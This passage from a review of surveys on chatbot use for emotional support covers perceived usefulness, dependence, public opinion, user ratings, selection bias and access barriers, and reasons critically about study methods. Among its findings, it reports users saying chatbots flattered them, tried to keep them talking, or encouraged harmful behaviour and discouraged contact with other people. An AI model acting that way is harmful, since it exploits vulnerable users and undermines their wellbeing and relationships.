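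These students show no sign of a gap between how they rated chatbots and whether they intended to use them. They thought chatbots were cheap and quick but not very useful, and most did not use them, which is consistent with the technology acceptance model. But 72 percent of the 282 said they did not need a chatbot's support, which is reason enough not to use one, whatever they thought of it. The survey also did not ask whether the students planned to use one later.

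Use has since become more common. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a national survey from November 2025 in which 24.1 percent of Americans aged 18 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Most users of all ages in the survey found the advice at least somewhat helpful. The question covered lifetime use and a broader kind of help, so the rise from 5 percent is partly due to the change of question. The team's own earlier survey, which used similar wording, allows a better comparison. Among people aged 12 to 21, the share rose from 13.1 percent in 2024 to 19.2 percent in 2025. In Belgium, *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2026) put the figure at 40.4 percent among first-year applied psychology students, who are not typical of students in general.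 The doubts that Rackoff and colleagues recorded may therefore have weakened, or people may have begun using chatbots in spite of them. Telling which is true would require repeated ratings from the same people.

### Dependence and willingness to see a professional

A person might rate a chatbot as useful because it helps, or because they have come to depend on it. Liu (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Emotional Dependence and the Substitution Effect*, examined this among professionals in large Chinese cities. Respondents rated how useful, easy to use and trustworthy they found AI chatbots. They also answered questions about emotional dependence, such as whether they found it hard to stop using the chatbot when feeling down. Other questions covered whether they would consult a psychologist about serious emotional difficulties.

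People who found chatbots more useful also reported more dependence, with a standardised weight of 0.778, meaning that a difference of one standard deviation in usefulness went with a difference of 0.778 standard deviations in dependence. More dependent people were less willing to see a psychologist, with weights between −0.237 and −0.449 in three separate models. Multiplying 0.778 by −0.449 gives an indirect effect of about −0.35, which is the part of the relation between usefulness and willingness to see a psychologist that runs through dependence.

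Liu concludes that thinking well of chatbots leads people to depend on them, and that this dependence makes people less willing to seek professional help. The order could just as well be the reverse, since people who dislike the idea of seeing a psychologist may rely on a chatbot instead and come to think well of it.

The study is also small. Liu recruited 138 people by asking participants to pass the survey on to others, but excluded unusable answers and people who had never used a chatbot, which left only 84. Answers to the trust questions were only weakly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha of 0.538). The link between heavy reliance on chatbots and reluctance to see a professional is tentative but worth following up. In this sample, more dependent users tended to rate chatbots as more useful, so the study offers little support for the idea that people become dependent on chatbots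 they think are useless.

### What answers from one sitting can show

Part of the link between perceived usefulness and intended use in all these studies may come from the questionnaire itself. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and some try to be consistent with their earlier answers. Alsalman and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that their usefulness and intention statements overlap. Someone who has just agreed that a chatbot may reduce their stress would find it awkward to say they wouldn't use one for support.

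In the Chinese survey by Yang and colleagues, the model accounted for 74 percent of the variation in how much people engaged with well-being chatbots. Much of that may come from overlap between engagement and one of its predictors, the intention to use the chatbots. People reported both in the same questionnaire, and the two scales were hard to tell apart. A ratio comparing the correlations between the scales with the correlations inside each one was 0.897, just under the researchers' limit of 0.90. A ratio of 1 would mean the scales measured the same thing.

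People intended more strongly to use the chatbot if they liked using it, felt encouraged by others or found that it suited their way of life. Neither the good or bad consequences they expected nor the belief that the chatbot was better than what it replaced reliably predicted intention independently of the other beliefs. That would fit people who return to a chatbot without thinking it superior to the alternatives. However, the beliefs were so closely correlated that a model based on 256 people cannot separate their effects with much confidence.

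*Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) analysed survey answers from 1,343 people in seven countries who already used chatbots for emotional support, so the answers are not about whether to start. Perceived benefits predicted use with a standardised weight of 0.476 and trust with one of 0.348. Among users without a college degree, trust had no reliable link with use, meaning that those who trusted the chatbot less used it about as much as others who saw the same benefits.

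The model's outcome is called "actual system use", but it is measured by agreement with three statements, for example that the chatbot is a regular part of the person's routine. Amat-Lefort and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend checking the answers against usage logs. They also had to drop a statement about feeling calmer after using the chatbot. They had intended it to describe a benefit, but answers to it correlated slightly more strongly with the statements about use than with those about benefits.

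Their benefits scale kept one statement that the chatbot's round-the-clock availability is a significant benefit and another about expressing feelings without fear of judgment. Someone who thinks a chatbot gives mediocre comfort but is glad to have it at one in the morning could therefore get a fairly high benefits score. If she also uses it often, she will appear in the model as someone who uses the chatbot because she rates it highly. Separate scores for the quality of the help and the ease of getting it would be needed to show the gap in her answers.

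Even with better scales, these models compare different people at one moment. They show that people who think more highly of chatbots usually report a stronger intention to use them, but not that a particular user would stop if her opinion fell. The researchers also did not observe anyone using a chatbot, so the models do not show whether people later do what they say they intend to do.

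## Polls and user surveys on how helpful chatbot support is

More Americans think chatbots harm than help people who turn to them for loneliness or depression, but most people who use chatbots for support say it helps them. About one in ten American adults uses chatbots for emotional support, so most of those who expect harm don't use them this way.

### What the public believes

In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked its panel whether chatbots do more to help or hurt people who use them for loneliness, depression and stress (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). For loneliness, 39 percent said they do more to hurt and 19 percent said they do more to help. The figures were 36 and 17 percent for depression, and closer for stress, at 29 and 22 percent. About three in ten people were unsure about each problem.

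| Age | Loneliness: hurt | Loneliness: help | Loneliness: not sure | Stress: hurt | Stress: help | Stress: not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 49% | 23% | 15% | 32% | 30% | 21% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 23% | 25% | 28% | 25% | 29% |
| 50–64 | 36% | 19% | 29% | 29% | 20% | 32% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 11% | 40% | 27% | 13% | 44% |

On loneliness, adults under 30 were the most likely to say chatbots hurt (49 percent), but they were also the least likely to be unsure. Among those who chose either help or hurt, about 32 percent of the youngest group chose help, compared with 26 percent of the oldest. On stress, nearly half of the youngest who took a side chose help, compared with a third of the oldest. Young adults gave more answers of both kinds, so the 49 percent doesn't mean that they think worse of chatbots than the oldest adults do.

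Opinion also varies by background and country. Asian Americans were the only racial or ethnic group in the Pew survey more likely to say that chatbots help lonely people (37 percent) than that they hurt them (25 percent). The Daily Tribune's *Survey finds generational split over AI companions* reports a YouGov poll in which 50 percent of Indonesians thought AI companions could improve personal connection and wellbeing, compared with 20 percent of Americans and 9 percent of Britons.

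The American public is even more negative when AI is compared with a professional. In YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems*, 57 percent of women and 53 percent of men said AI is worse than people at conducting therapy. Six percent of Americans said they had used AI for therapy.

### How many people use chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support range from 6 percent to more than half, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded. In one YouGov poll, 14 percent of respondents had talked to AI for companionship and 25 percent had asked it for advice on a personal matter. Someone who asked a chatbot whether to lend money to a brother would be in the second group but probably wouldn't call it therapy.

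Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 10 percent of US adults use chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4 percent for companionship, based on a survey in February 2026. The much-quoted figure of 27 percent is the share of internet-using adults described as "AI companion users" in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). It comes from a May 2026 poll by Elon University, which worked with the Washington Post on the questions and hired YouGov to do the interviews.

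People counted as companion users if they had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves. Two-thirds had used it for entertainment, 32 percent had discussed their feelings or things on their minds, and 20 percent had used it when lonely. Since companion users made up 27 percent of internet-using adults, about 9 percent of those adults talk to AI about their feelings, which is close to Pew's figure.

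Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a George Mason University survey of 507 American adults in December 2025, in which 53.6 percent used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. That is five times the figure Pew found two months later. The George Mason question is broader, since it would count people who asked a chatbot for a breathing exercise, and the samples probably differ too.

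Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37 percent of UK adults have used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing, including 64 percent of those aged 25 to 34 and 15 percent of those 55 and over. This definition is again wide and includes people who tried a chatbot once. Britons are also among the most doubtful about AI companions, but someone who doubts that companion apps do any good may still ask ChatGPT how to sleep better.

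Young adults in the United States are also more likely than older ones to use chatbots for emotional support. One in five adults under 30 does so, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. So the age group that most often says chatbots hurt lonely people also uses them most for support. This resembles a rating–intention gap, but the users and the critics may be different people. Both poll results would be possible even if every young user were among the 23 percent who said that chatbots help with loneliness.

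People in distress are more likely to use chatbots for support. In *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*, Dorit Hadar Shoval and colleagues surveyed 584 adults who already used generative AI. Overall, 29.3 percent had turned to it for emotional support or coping advice, compared with 47.0 percent of those in severe distress. Gawel (2026) covered the study in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* when a journal published it in November 2026.

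Distress predicted use of AI for emotional support better than anything else the study measured. It also looked at attachment, meaning how people tend to relate to those they are close to. People who worry about rejection used AI for support more often, but largely because they were more distressed. People who avoid closeness and dislike depending on others used it less than equally distressed people who don't, which may be surprising because a chatbot doesn't require closeness in return. The study measured who uses AI, not whether it helps them, so the high rate of use among severely distressed people is evidence of need but little evidence of how good the help is.

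### How users rate the help they get

The 1,000 companion users in the Elon poll were mostly positive about AI support. The Imagining the Digital Future Center reports that 59 percent agreed that AI gives them the support they need, and 51 percent agreed that talking to it helps them feel better when stressed or upset. After using AI, 77 percent often or sometimes felt better and 65 percent often or sometimes felt comforted, while 16 percent often or sometimes felt worse. Half found AI very or moderately helpful for talking about their mental health.

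Some of these figures would be higher if they counted only people who had discussed the topic with AI. In its detailed results, *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 39 percent of respondents found AI very or moderately helpful with romantic and sexual problems, but 37 percent never discussed these problems with AI. Among those who did, about 61 percent found it very or moderately helpful, and one in five found it not helpful. The 50 percent for mental health comes from the same set of questions, so it probably understates how helpful AI seems to people who discuss their mental health with it.

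Users also reported problems. More than a third said their chatbot at times agreed with them too much, 27 percent said it seemed to want to keep them talking, and 15 percent said it made them feel less in touch with reality. Fewer said it at times made them feel lonely (7 percent) or discouraged them from talking with other people (6 percent).

Survey respondents judged chatbots' effect on loneliness more favorably when asked about themselves than when asked about others. In May 2026, Verasight asked 496 US adults how chatbots had affected their own loneliness (*For many users, AI chatbots don't affect loneliness*). Four in ten had never interacted with a chatbot. Of the others, about 75 percent reported no change, 17 percent said their loneliness was better and 8 percent said it was worse. That is a ratio of about two to one in favor of "better", roughly the reverse of the Pew survey, in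 which people judging the effect on others chose "hurt" over "help" by about the same margin. Verasight's ratio is rough because only about 50 people felt better and 25 felt worse, and many of its respondents had presumably never used a chatbot for company.

Someone may think that chatbots are good for her but bad for a lonely teenager, and she could be right about both. Most companion users in the Elon poll predicted that AI would increase social isolation and loneliness, even though few said that it had made them lonely. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a separate Elon poll in which 69 percent of US adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, yet most people also reacted positively to their own use of it.

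### What users found helpful and unhelpful

In April 2024, Luo, Wang and colleagues ran the earliest detailed survey of people who used ChatGPT repeatedly for emotional support, questioning 270 of them in 29 countries (*Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, 2025). On a four-point scale, 37 percent called ChatGPT very helpful, 36 percent helpful and 26 percent a little helpful, while one person chose "not helpful at all".

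People also described a particular occasion and how it felt, and these accounts were more mixed than the ratings. Those who found ChatGPT helpful wrote about getting quick, practical information, feeling listened to, and being able to say anything without burdening someone. Some said they behaved differently afterwards, for example by speaking to a partner with more confidence. One man wrote about his father's death and felt the replies came from someone who cared, though he knew no such person was writing them.

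Users mostly complained that the replies were cold and too general. Some found the advice repetitive or too obvious to be worth reading, and others felt more alone afterwards because they thought the empathy was fake. Several were upset when ChatGPT referred them elsewhere, including a man who wrote, "Not helpful at all, only told me to visit a doctor." Luo and colleagues suggest that these users had triggered safety rules about subjects such as suicide and mistook the standard reply for coldness in the chatbot. Others were embarrassed to have confided in a machine. Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, so the complaints about stiff replies may apply less now, but users could still object that no person is behind the replies.

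The more recent *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed two groups of Belgian users between October 2025 and March 2026. One group was 73 psychology students who took part for course credit, and the other was 276 members of the public who responded to open calls on LinkedIn, in newspapers and at lectures.

| Share of each group | Students | General public |
|---|---|---|
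| Found the conversations rather or very helpful | 53% | 80% |
| Found them rather or very unhelpful | 14% | 1% |
| Would probably or definitely recommend this use | 18% | 45% |
| Had a negative experience | 4% | 11% |

Negative experiences mostly involved feeling misunderstood or being flattered. In both groups far more people found the chatbot helpful than would recommend it. This gap is similar to the one in the Elon poll between users' own experiences and their predictions for society, because recommending a chatbot also means judging how it would affect someone else. The students' doubts may come partly from their course, as the researchers suggest, since people training in psychology are likely to value professional help.

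A quarter of the students gave good support as a reason for using a chatbot, while 63 percent mentioned its constant availability. Many seem to regard it as adequate help that is available when they want it.

At least one survey has found much more discontent. *Survey*, by Iraola Iribarren, reports on a poll of 19,000 adults in 18 countries for the insurer AXA, in which more than six in ten sought mental health advice from AI and 45 percent were dissatisfied with it. If most of those dissatisfied people still use AI, they would be the clearest example yet of people returning to support they rate poorly. But many of them may have tried it once and stopped.

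### Asking users to compare AI with people

Few pollsters ask users to choose between a chatbot and the people they know, but the Elon pollsters asked 1,000 companion users whether in general they would "rather have a conversation with AI, or with friends or family members". Friends or family were the choice of 59 percent and AI of 11 percent, while 27 percent said they valued both similarly. Asked how they would feel "if you could no longer talk to AI about personal matters", 24 percent of the same users said they would miss it a lot and 40 percent said they would miss it a bit.

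These answers show that the comparative form of the rating–intention gap exists within individuals. Fifty-nine percent would rather talk with friends or family, and 64 percent would miss talking to AI. These shares add up to 123 percent, so at least 23 percent must have given both answers, and as many as 59 percent could have. Missing conversations with AI is not quite the same as planning to use it, but all the respondents had used AI in the past six months.

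Rainie and Husser also split the answers by how much people used AI and how sociable they were.

| Would rather talk with | Light AI users | Heavy AI users | Less sociable people | Very sociable people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends or family | 80% | 46% | 43% | 70% |
| AI | 2% | 15% | 23% | 4% |
| Both valued similarly | 14% | 37% | 29% | 23% |

Even among the heaviest users, three times as many preferred people as preferred AI, so people can use AI often without thinking it is better company. But heavy users were much more likely than other users to rate the two equally. They may have come to like AI more through using it, or used it more because they liked it from the start. The question also was not specifically about emotional support. Someone might prefer her family for conversation but a chatbot for confessing that she has lost money gambling.

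AI appeared to do much better on another question in the same poll, where 39 percent agreed that it "understands me better than most people" and 40 percent disagreed. Someone could agree and still feel that her husband understands her far better, since most people are strangers or acquaintances. Fifty-three percent of the less sociable users agreed, compared with 30 percent of the very sociable.

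Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), reports a recruitment site's survey of 1,110 young South Korean jobseekers. When worried, 31 percent turned first to a friend, 26 percent to AI, 18 percent to family, 13 percent to a partner and 4 percent to a professional counsellor. AI ranked ahead of family, but people may turn first to whatever is easiest to reach and save serious conversations for later.

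In November 2026 the polling company Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third of whom had used AI as a companion. As Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, young people in most countries were more likely to rate the quality of that companionship as medium than as high or low. The share who rated it high ranged from 12 percent in Poland to almost half in Australia. Gallup's researchers warned against comparing these ratings with those for human friends, because young people may expect different things of each. A high rating could mean only that a chatbot met someone's expectations of a chatbot, so separate ratings cannot replace a direct comparison.

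People who have also had therapy are better placed than most to compare it with chatbot support. In the Belgian survey, 58 percent of the students and 82 percent of the public sample had received psychological treatment or were receiving it. Almost two-thirds of those in the public sample who were currently in treatment had not told their therapist about the chatbot. The researchers didn't ask respondents whether the chatbot or therapy was better, but some compared them when adding their own reasons for using a chatbot. Four people in the public sample wrote that it was better than professional support, including one who claimed to get more from it than from years of therapy. Another four described it as an addition to professional help. These comments are too few to show what the other respondents thought.

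### Why user ratings run high

Surveys of users leave out people who have stopped using chatbots, and this can raise the ratings a great deal. Suppose 100 people try a chatbot for support, and 60 find it helpful and 40 don't. If all but five of the dissatisfied people stop using it, a later survey will reach 65 users, and 92 percent of them will call it helpful, compared with 60 percent of everyone who tried it.

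Luo and colleagues started with 4,387 members of an online research panel and invited only those who had used ChatGPT at least three times in the past year and who listed emotional or mental health needs among their purposes for using AI. Someone who had tried it for a panic attack, hated it and since used it only for cover letters would have had little reason to list emotional needs. The researchers then excluded anyone who had used ChatGPT for support only once or twice. The remaining people had all gone back repeatedly, so many of them were unlikely to call it useless.

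Some people never start using chatbots because they expect harm. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a survey of chatbot use for health information, suggests how strong this effect could be. It found that 60 percent of Americans who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21 percent of those who were more concerned. Among users, 47 percent found the information extremely or very helpful, 48 percent somewhat helpful and 5 percent not very or not at all helpful. Most of this use was unrelated to emotional support, but a similar split between enthusiasts and sceptics would raise ratings there too.

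Recruitment can add to the effect. The Belgian volunteers answered a call for people who use chatbots for their mental health and took part without pay, so they were probably keen users. More than 40 percent of them had such conversations at least weekly, compared with 10 percent of the students. This may explain much of the difference between 80 and 53 percent, though the volunteers were also a generation older on average.

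Some people may stop using chatbots because they feel much better after a few conversations, and surveys of current users would miss them as well as those who left dissatisfied. But there are probably enough former users who would never go back to affect the results. Healthcare Management's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37 percent of adults in the British poll said they wouldn't consider using AI for their mental health in future. If pollsters published how many of these people had already tried it, it would be much easier to judge how far current users' ratings overstate the help that people get.

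The rating scales also make it easy to give a favourable answer. Three of the four options that Luo and colleagues offered were some degree of helpful, so a person who got one usable idea from an hour with ChatGPT had to rate it either at least a little helpful or not helpful at all. A rating of "very helpful" also doesn't show whether a friend would have helped more.

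## Surveys on access: cost, waiting times and the wish not to burden others

In surveys, the price of therapy and the length of waiting lists matter to many chatbot users, but at least as many are reluctant to talk to the people around them. This only partly supports a common explanation from charities and researchers, who usually have price and waiting lists in mind when they suggest that people use a chatbot because they can't get the friend or therapist they believe would help them more.

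Three different problems can keep people from getting human support: structural barriers such as the price of therapy, having nobody to confide in, and not wanting to burden the friends they have. Cheaper therapy wouldn't solve the last two.

The woman who wrote to ChatGPT after quarrelling with her sister is harder to classify. Her friend was asleep, so she could say that nobody was available. But the friend would probably have answered the phone, so the woman could also say she didn't want to wake her. If a survey offers both answers, people in her position may choose either or both.

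### How many people go without care

Many people with mental health problems get no treatment. SAMHSA (2025), the US government agency for mental health and substance use, estimates that 61.5 million American adults had a mental illness in 2024 and that 52.1 percent of them received treatment, which leaves more than 29 million who didn't. Among the 14.6 million with a serious mental illness, 70.8 percent received treatment.

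The position in England is similar. Gilbert (2026), in *Unequal benefits, unequal harms*, cites official figures showing that about half of people with common mental health problems receive treatment, mostly medication. The *Community mental health survey 2025*, run by England's care regulator, the CQC, covered 12,319 people treated by community mental health services. Support for people waiting for care had improved, but the CQC still called the services' overall performance poor.

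These figures show that lack of care could explain a lot of chatbot use, but not that the people without care are the ones using chatbots. Some untreated people don't want treatment, and some people count as treated because they have a prescription, though they may have nobody to talk to.

Even people with a therapist can lack help when they want it. Gilbert had a psychiatrist and a therapist when he cut his dose of an anti-anxiety drug and suffered several days of withdrawal. He asked ChatGPT whether withdrawal could be causing his symptoms, and over the next few weeks he turned to it more and more for reassurance. His therapist told him to stop. Gilbert later cut back but still uses ChatGPT, and he no longer has therapy.

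### What users in Britain give as their reasons

Mental Health UK commissioned a poll of 2,000 British adults in October and November 2025 and asked those who had used chatbots for their mental health why. Of these users, 41 percent cited ease of access, 24 percent cited long waits for mental health support, and 24 percent cited discomfort about discussing mental health with friends or family. The charity's chief executive said that people turn to AI "often because services are overstretched". The poll supports this explanation for about a quarter of users, but just as many were uncomfortable talking to people they knew.

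The 41 percent is harder to interpret. Someone who can't get a counsellor would probably cite ease of access, but so might someone who could see one next week but finds it easier to open an app.

Mind, a second British charity, reports in *Experts raise the alarm over rise in use of AI* (2026) that 60 percent of people who had used chatbots for their mental health in the past year had done so instead of using formal support, such as a GP or talking therapy. Of these people, according to Mind, 31 percent preferred AI, 18 percent couldn't get formal support, and 11 percent said the available support didn't meet their needs.

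Those three figures add up to 60, so they may be shares of all users rather than of the group Mind describes. If so, about half of the people who used a chatbot instead of formal support preferred it, and 30 percent couldn't get formal support. Either way, people who preferred AI outnumbered those who couldn't get formal support by 31 to 18.

A preference for AI over formal support may still reflect poor access. A person may be comparing the chatbot with the service available to them, including its waiting list, and might choose differently if a therapist were free that afternoon. In the same survey, 84 percent said it was important to have human support alongside AI tools.

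American polls about health in general also suggest that more people turn to chatbots for speed than because of price. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that most people who asked chatbots about health wanted quick advice. About one in five gave difficulty affording or getting care as a major reason, and the share was higher among younger and poorer people. PBS reports that about four in ten wanted help outside business hours, three in ten didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and two in ten were too embarrassed to talk to a person. In West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), more than half of those who used AI for health said they used it to supplement care. These polls are only a rough guide to emotional support, because asking about a rash is quite different from talking about a quarrel.

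### Not wanting to be a burden

The most detailed survey of people's reasons is *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, in which Varadarajan and colleagues questioned 202 American chatbot users with recent mental health problems. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. About half of the participants had had suicidal thoughts in the previous year.

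Participants ticked every reason they had for using AI for emotional support. The table shows seven of the answers.

| Reason for using AI | Share | Kind of obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry another person | 62.4% | Social cost |
| Worried about judgement or misunderstanding | 53.0% | Social cost |
| Had no one they trusted to talk to | 40.1% | Nobody to ask |
| Wanted professional support but could not afford it | 30.7% | Structural |
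| Wanted professional support but could not get it soon enough | 29.2% | Structural |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough for professional help | 27.7% | Own view of need |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% | Fear of consequences |

The wish not to burden others was a reason for 126 people, while 81 said they had no one they trusted. At least 45 people, more than a fifth of the sample, must therefore have given the wish as a reason without saying they had no one they trusted, so it wasn't just another sign of having nobody.

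People could also have practical reasons to fear telling a professional. One participant worried about being admitted to hospital because nobody else could look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's disease.

When participants then chose their most important reason, 49.0 percent picked one that the researchers call interpersonal, 18.8 percent picked the cost or delay of professional support, and 5.9 percent picked distrust or fear of the healthcare system. Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that AI may fill a gap for people who lack someone they feel able to tell, and not only for those who lack access to care.

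However, the 49.0 percent overstates people's reluctance to ask others for help. The interpersonal group contained four possible answers and the cost-and-delay group only two, so people had more chances to choose an interpersonal one. The averages per answer are much closer, at about 12 and 9 percent. Two of the four interpersonal answers were also about having nobody to turn to, either at all or at that moment. Someone whose only confidant was asleep would count as having an interpersonal reason even if they felt free to ask for help.

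It is safer to compare single answers. Not wanting to burden someone was the most important reason for 17.8 percent of participants, nearly as many as named cost or delay. When all the reasons people ticked are counted, between 31 and 60 percent must have chosen cost, delay or both, depending on how many chose both. So the social difficulty of asking for help seems to matter about as much as structural barriers in this group, and possibly more.

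Most participants were already getting some care, with 71.3 percent in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. This is evidence against the idea that people use chatbots because they cannot get health care. But only 49.0 percent were in therapy, and 22.3 percent were on medication alone. Those in therapy might still have had to wait days for their next session, and 56.9 percent of all participants often used AI to get through moments of intense distress.

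For 16.3 percent, or about 33 people, AI was the only mental health support they used. Seventy percent of them had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. The survey doesn't show whether they turned to AI because they had nothing else or stopped turning to other people after they began using it.

Three-quarters of participants (74.8 percent) found AI support helpful or relieving often or very often, and 3.0 percent found it harmful that often. Even so, 81.2 percent had at some point received generic or repetitive replies. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that people who expect to worry or exhaust others may keep returning to AI despite inadequate replies because it is still the easiest support to reach. That would produce a rating–intention gap even in people who have friends and a therapist, but the survey didn't test this.

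People may also overestimate the burden they place on others. Varadarajan and colleagues cite experiments in which people underestimated how willing others were to help them. They add that this may not hold in a mental health crisis or an unsafe relationship.

Participants who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year reported about the same benefits as the others, but more problems, with small to medium differences. They relied on AI more (Cohen's *d* of 0.47) and more often had harmful or destabilising experiences (0.42). They were also more likely to have received replies that encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people or reinforced an unfounded belief (0.57). Ratings of helpfulness alone would have shown little difference between the two groups. The survey can't show whether the chatbots made anyone worse or whether people in greater distress had different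 conversations to begin with.

### Barriers, ratings and use among users of Ash

A barrier to human help can explain the rating–intention gap only if it makes people use a chatbot more without making them think better of it. *Talking to a Human as an Attitudinal Barrier* (Stamatis, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on this from users of Ash, a chatbot built for emotional support. Two of the paper's four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and helped fund a third author's research.

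The researchers emailed a survey to known users and studied 395 who had written about their experience of therapy or their reasons for never having had it. Two coders recorded whether each person mentioned shame or stigma, difficulty getting therapy (such as waiting lists or lack of appointments), or cost and insurance. The researchers related these barriers to how much people thought Ash could help them, on a scale from 1 to 5, and to their number of sessions.

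| Barrier mentioned | People | Helpfulness rating | Number of sessions | More than 30 sessions (with barrier / without) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame or stigma | 74 | 0.45 higher | 20% lower, not significant | 27.0% / 33.1% |
| Difficulty getting therapy | 69 | 0.31 higher | 64% higher | 40.6% / 30.1% |
| Cost or insurance | 96 | 0.13 higher, not significant | 70% higher | 36.5% / 30.4% |

People who mentioned cost used Ash more but didn't clearly rate it as more helpful, while people who mentioned shame rated it as more helpful but didn't use it more. This pattern is roughly what interdependence theory would predict, since a person's use of a chatbot can depend on the alternatives even when their opinion of it doesn't. It is also the best sign in these surveys that structural barriers can affect use without affecting ratings.

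The evidence has several weaknesses, though. A few very heavy users may account for much of the 70 percent, because half of the sample had 12 sessions or fewer and one person had 1,680. For cost, the difference in the share of people with more than 30 sessions is only six percentage points. The researchers also didn't adjust for how long people had been using Ash. They found usage records for 307 of the 395 people and, judging by their averages, counted the other 88 as having no sessions. Some of those 88 may have signed up with a different email address.

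The researchers also identified barriers imprecisely. They asked people who had never seen a professional why they hadn't, but they asked everyone else, about three-quarters of the sample, only for "any other thoughts" about the experience. Someone who had struggled to pay for therapy but wrote about a rude therapist would count as having no cost barrier. Ash was free at the time, and Stamatis and colleagues suggest that price may affect who starts using such a tool more than how helpful its users find it.

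Of 258 users who compared Ash, a chatbot app designed for emotional support, with therapy they had had, 67.1 percent rated Ash as more helpful. They had signed up for the app and then answered its maker's survey, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most people who had tried it. Shame was associated with a higher rating of Ash only among users who had seen a professional, where the difference was 0.62 points, compared with 0.03 among those who never had. Some people who can get therapy may therefore still find it hard to be open with a therapist.

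### Why better-off people use chatbots more

Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked the users in their seven-country survey how far they agreed with statements about the benefits of chatbots. In their summary of the results, round-the-clock availability came first with an average of 4.26 out of 5, followed by being cheaper than therapy (4.12) and being able to express feelings without fear of judgement (4.09). Useful advice averaged 4.06, so users evidently valued what the chatbot told them almost as much as how easy it was to reach.

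In Amat-Lefort and colleagues' full sample of 4,641 people, which included non-users, better-off people used chatbots more. One might expect the opposite if people used chatbots mainly for lack of human help. Respondents placed themselves on a ten-step ladder, with the worst off in society on step 1 and the best off on step 10. The published counts give the following shares.

| Step on the ladder | People | Used a chatbot for emotional support |
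|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 458 | 17% |
| 4–6 | 2,250 | 24% |
| 7 | 994 | 31% |
| 8–10 | 939 | 45% |

Married or partnered people were about as likely as single people to use chatbots for support (about 31 percent compared with 32 percent). Those with partners may have been reluctant to confide in them, or may have wanted to talk about the partner.

The comparison by social status doesn't adjust for age or country. Age matters a great deal, since 63 percent of people aged 25 to 34 were users, compared with only 7 percent of those aged 65 and over. In a separate analysis that did adjust for both, people near the top of the ladder had more favourable views of chatbots and used them more. But that analysis covered only users, so it can't show that higher status makes people more likely to start. People who put themselves on the top step may also tend to choose the top of other scales.

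Recruitment may have affected the figures too. The sample included between 184 and 200 users from each country, which suggests the recruiters were filling a quota. In Britain 59 percent of 312 people were users, while Mental Health UK found 37 percent in a larger, nationally representative poll taken at almost the same time. Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest that long waits for the National Health Service or stigma could explain the high British figure, but their survey didn't test either explanation.

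In Leiden University's *AI as a listening ear*, Amat-Lefort says the team had "expected AI to make support more accessible for everyone". The researchers think better-off people may have adopted AI earlier and may be better at using it. The article describes them as having higher incomes, though the ladder measures how people see their own place in society.

Access could still matter under this explanation. Suppose that 80 percent of well-off people and 40 percent of poor people use chatbots for any purpose. If 30 percent of the well-off users and 50 percent of the poor users turn to them for emotional support, then 24 percent of all well-off people and 20 percent of all poor people do so. Use for support would be more common among well-off people overall, even though poor chatbot users were more likely to use them this way. KFF's finding that poorer users more often cite cost would fit this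 pattern.

The results from the seven countries therefore count against the idea that chatbots mainly serve people who can't afford anything else. *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* also provides evidence against it, having found no clear link between thinking therapy unaffordable and planning to use AI. But neither survey shows that access is unimportant to chatbot users, and people with money may still have no one to talk to at one in the morning.

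### Who the surveys miss

Defenders of the access explanation can reply that these surveys miss the people with the least access to care, who may have neither the internet connection nor the time to join a paid online panel. This reply is particularly strong against the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, which has done the most to shift attention from cost to the wish not to burden others.

Participants in that survey needed either a professional diagnosis or a recent history of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, or emergency or inpatient care. Someone who had been depressed for years but could never afford a diagnosis would not have qualified without such a history. Nearly all participants (94.6 percent) had received a diagnosis at some point in their lives, so they had seen a professional at least once. Only 15.3 percent had gone without professional care in the past year, whereas SAMHSA's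 figures imply that 47.9 percent of American adults with a mental illness went untreated.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose cost or delay is the main reason for 15 percent of users in care and 40 percent of those who aren't. In a sample where 15 percent have no care, the overall share would be about 19 percent, close to what Varadarajan and colleagues found. If 48 percent had no care, it would be 27 percent. The percentages for the two groups are invented, but they suggest that a better sample could make structural barriers look considerably more important, though still not the main reason for most people.

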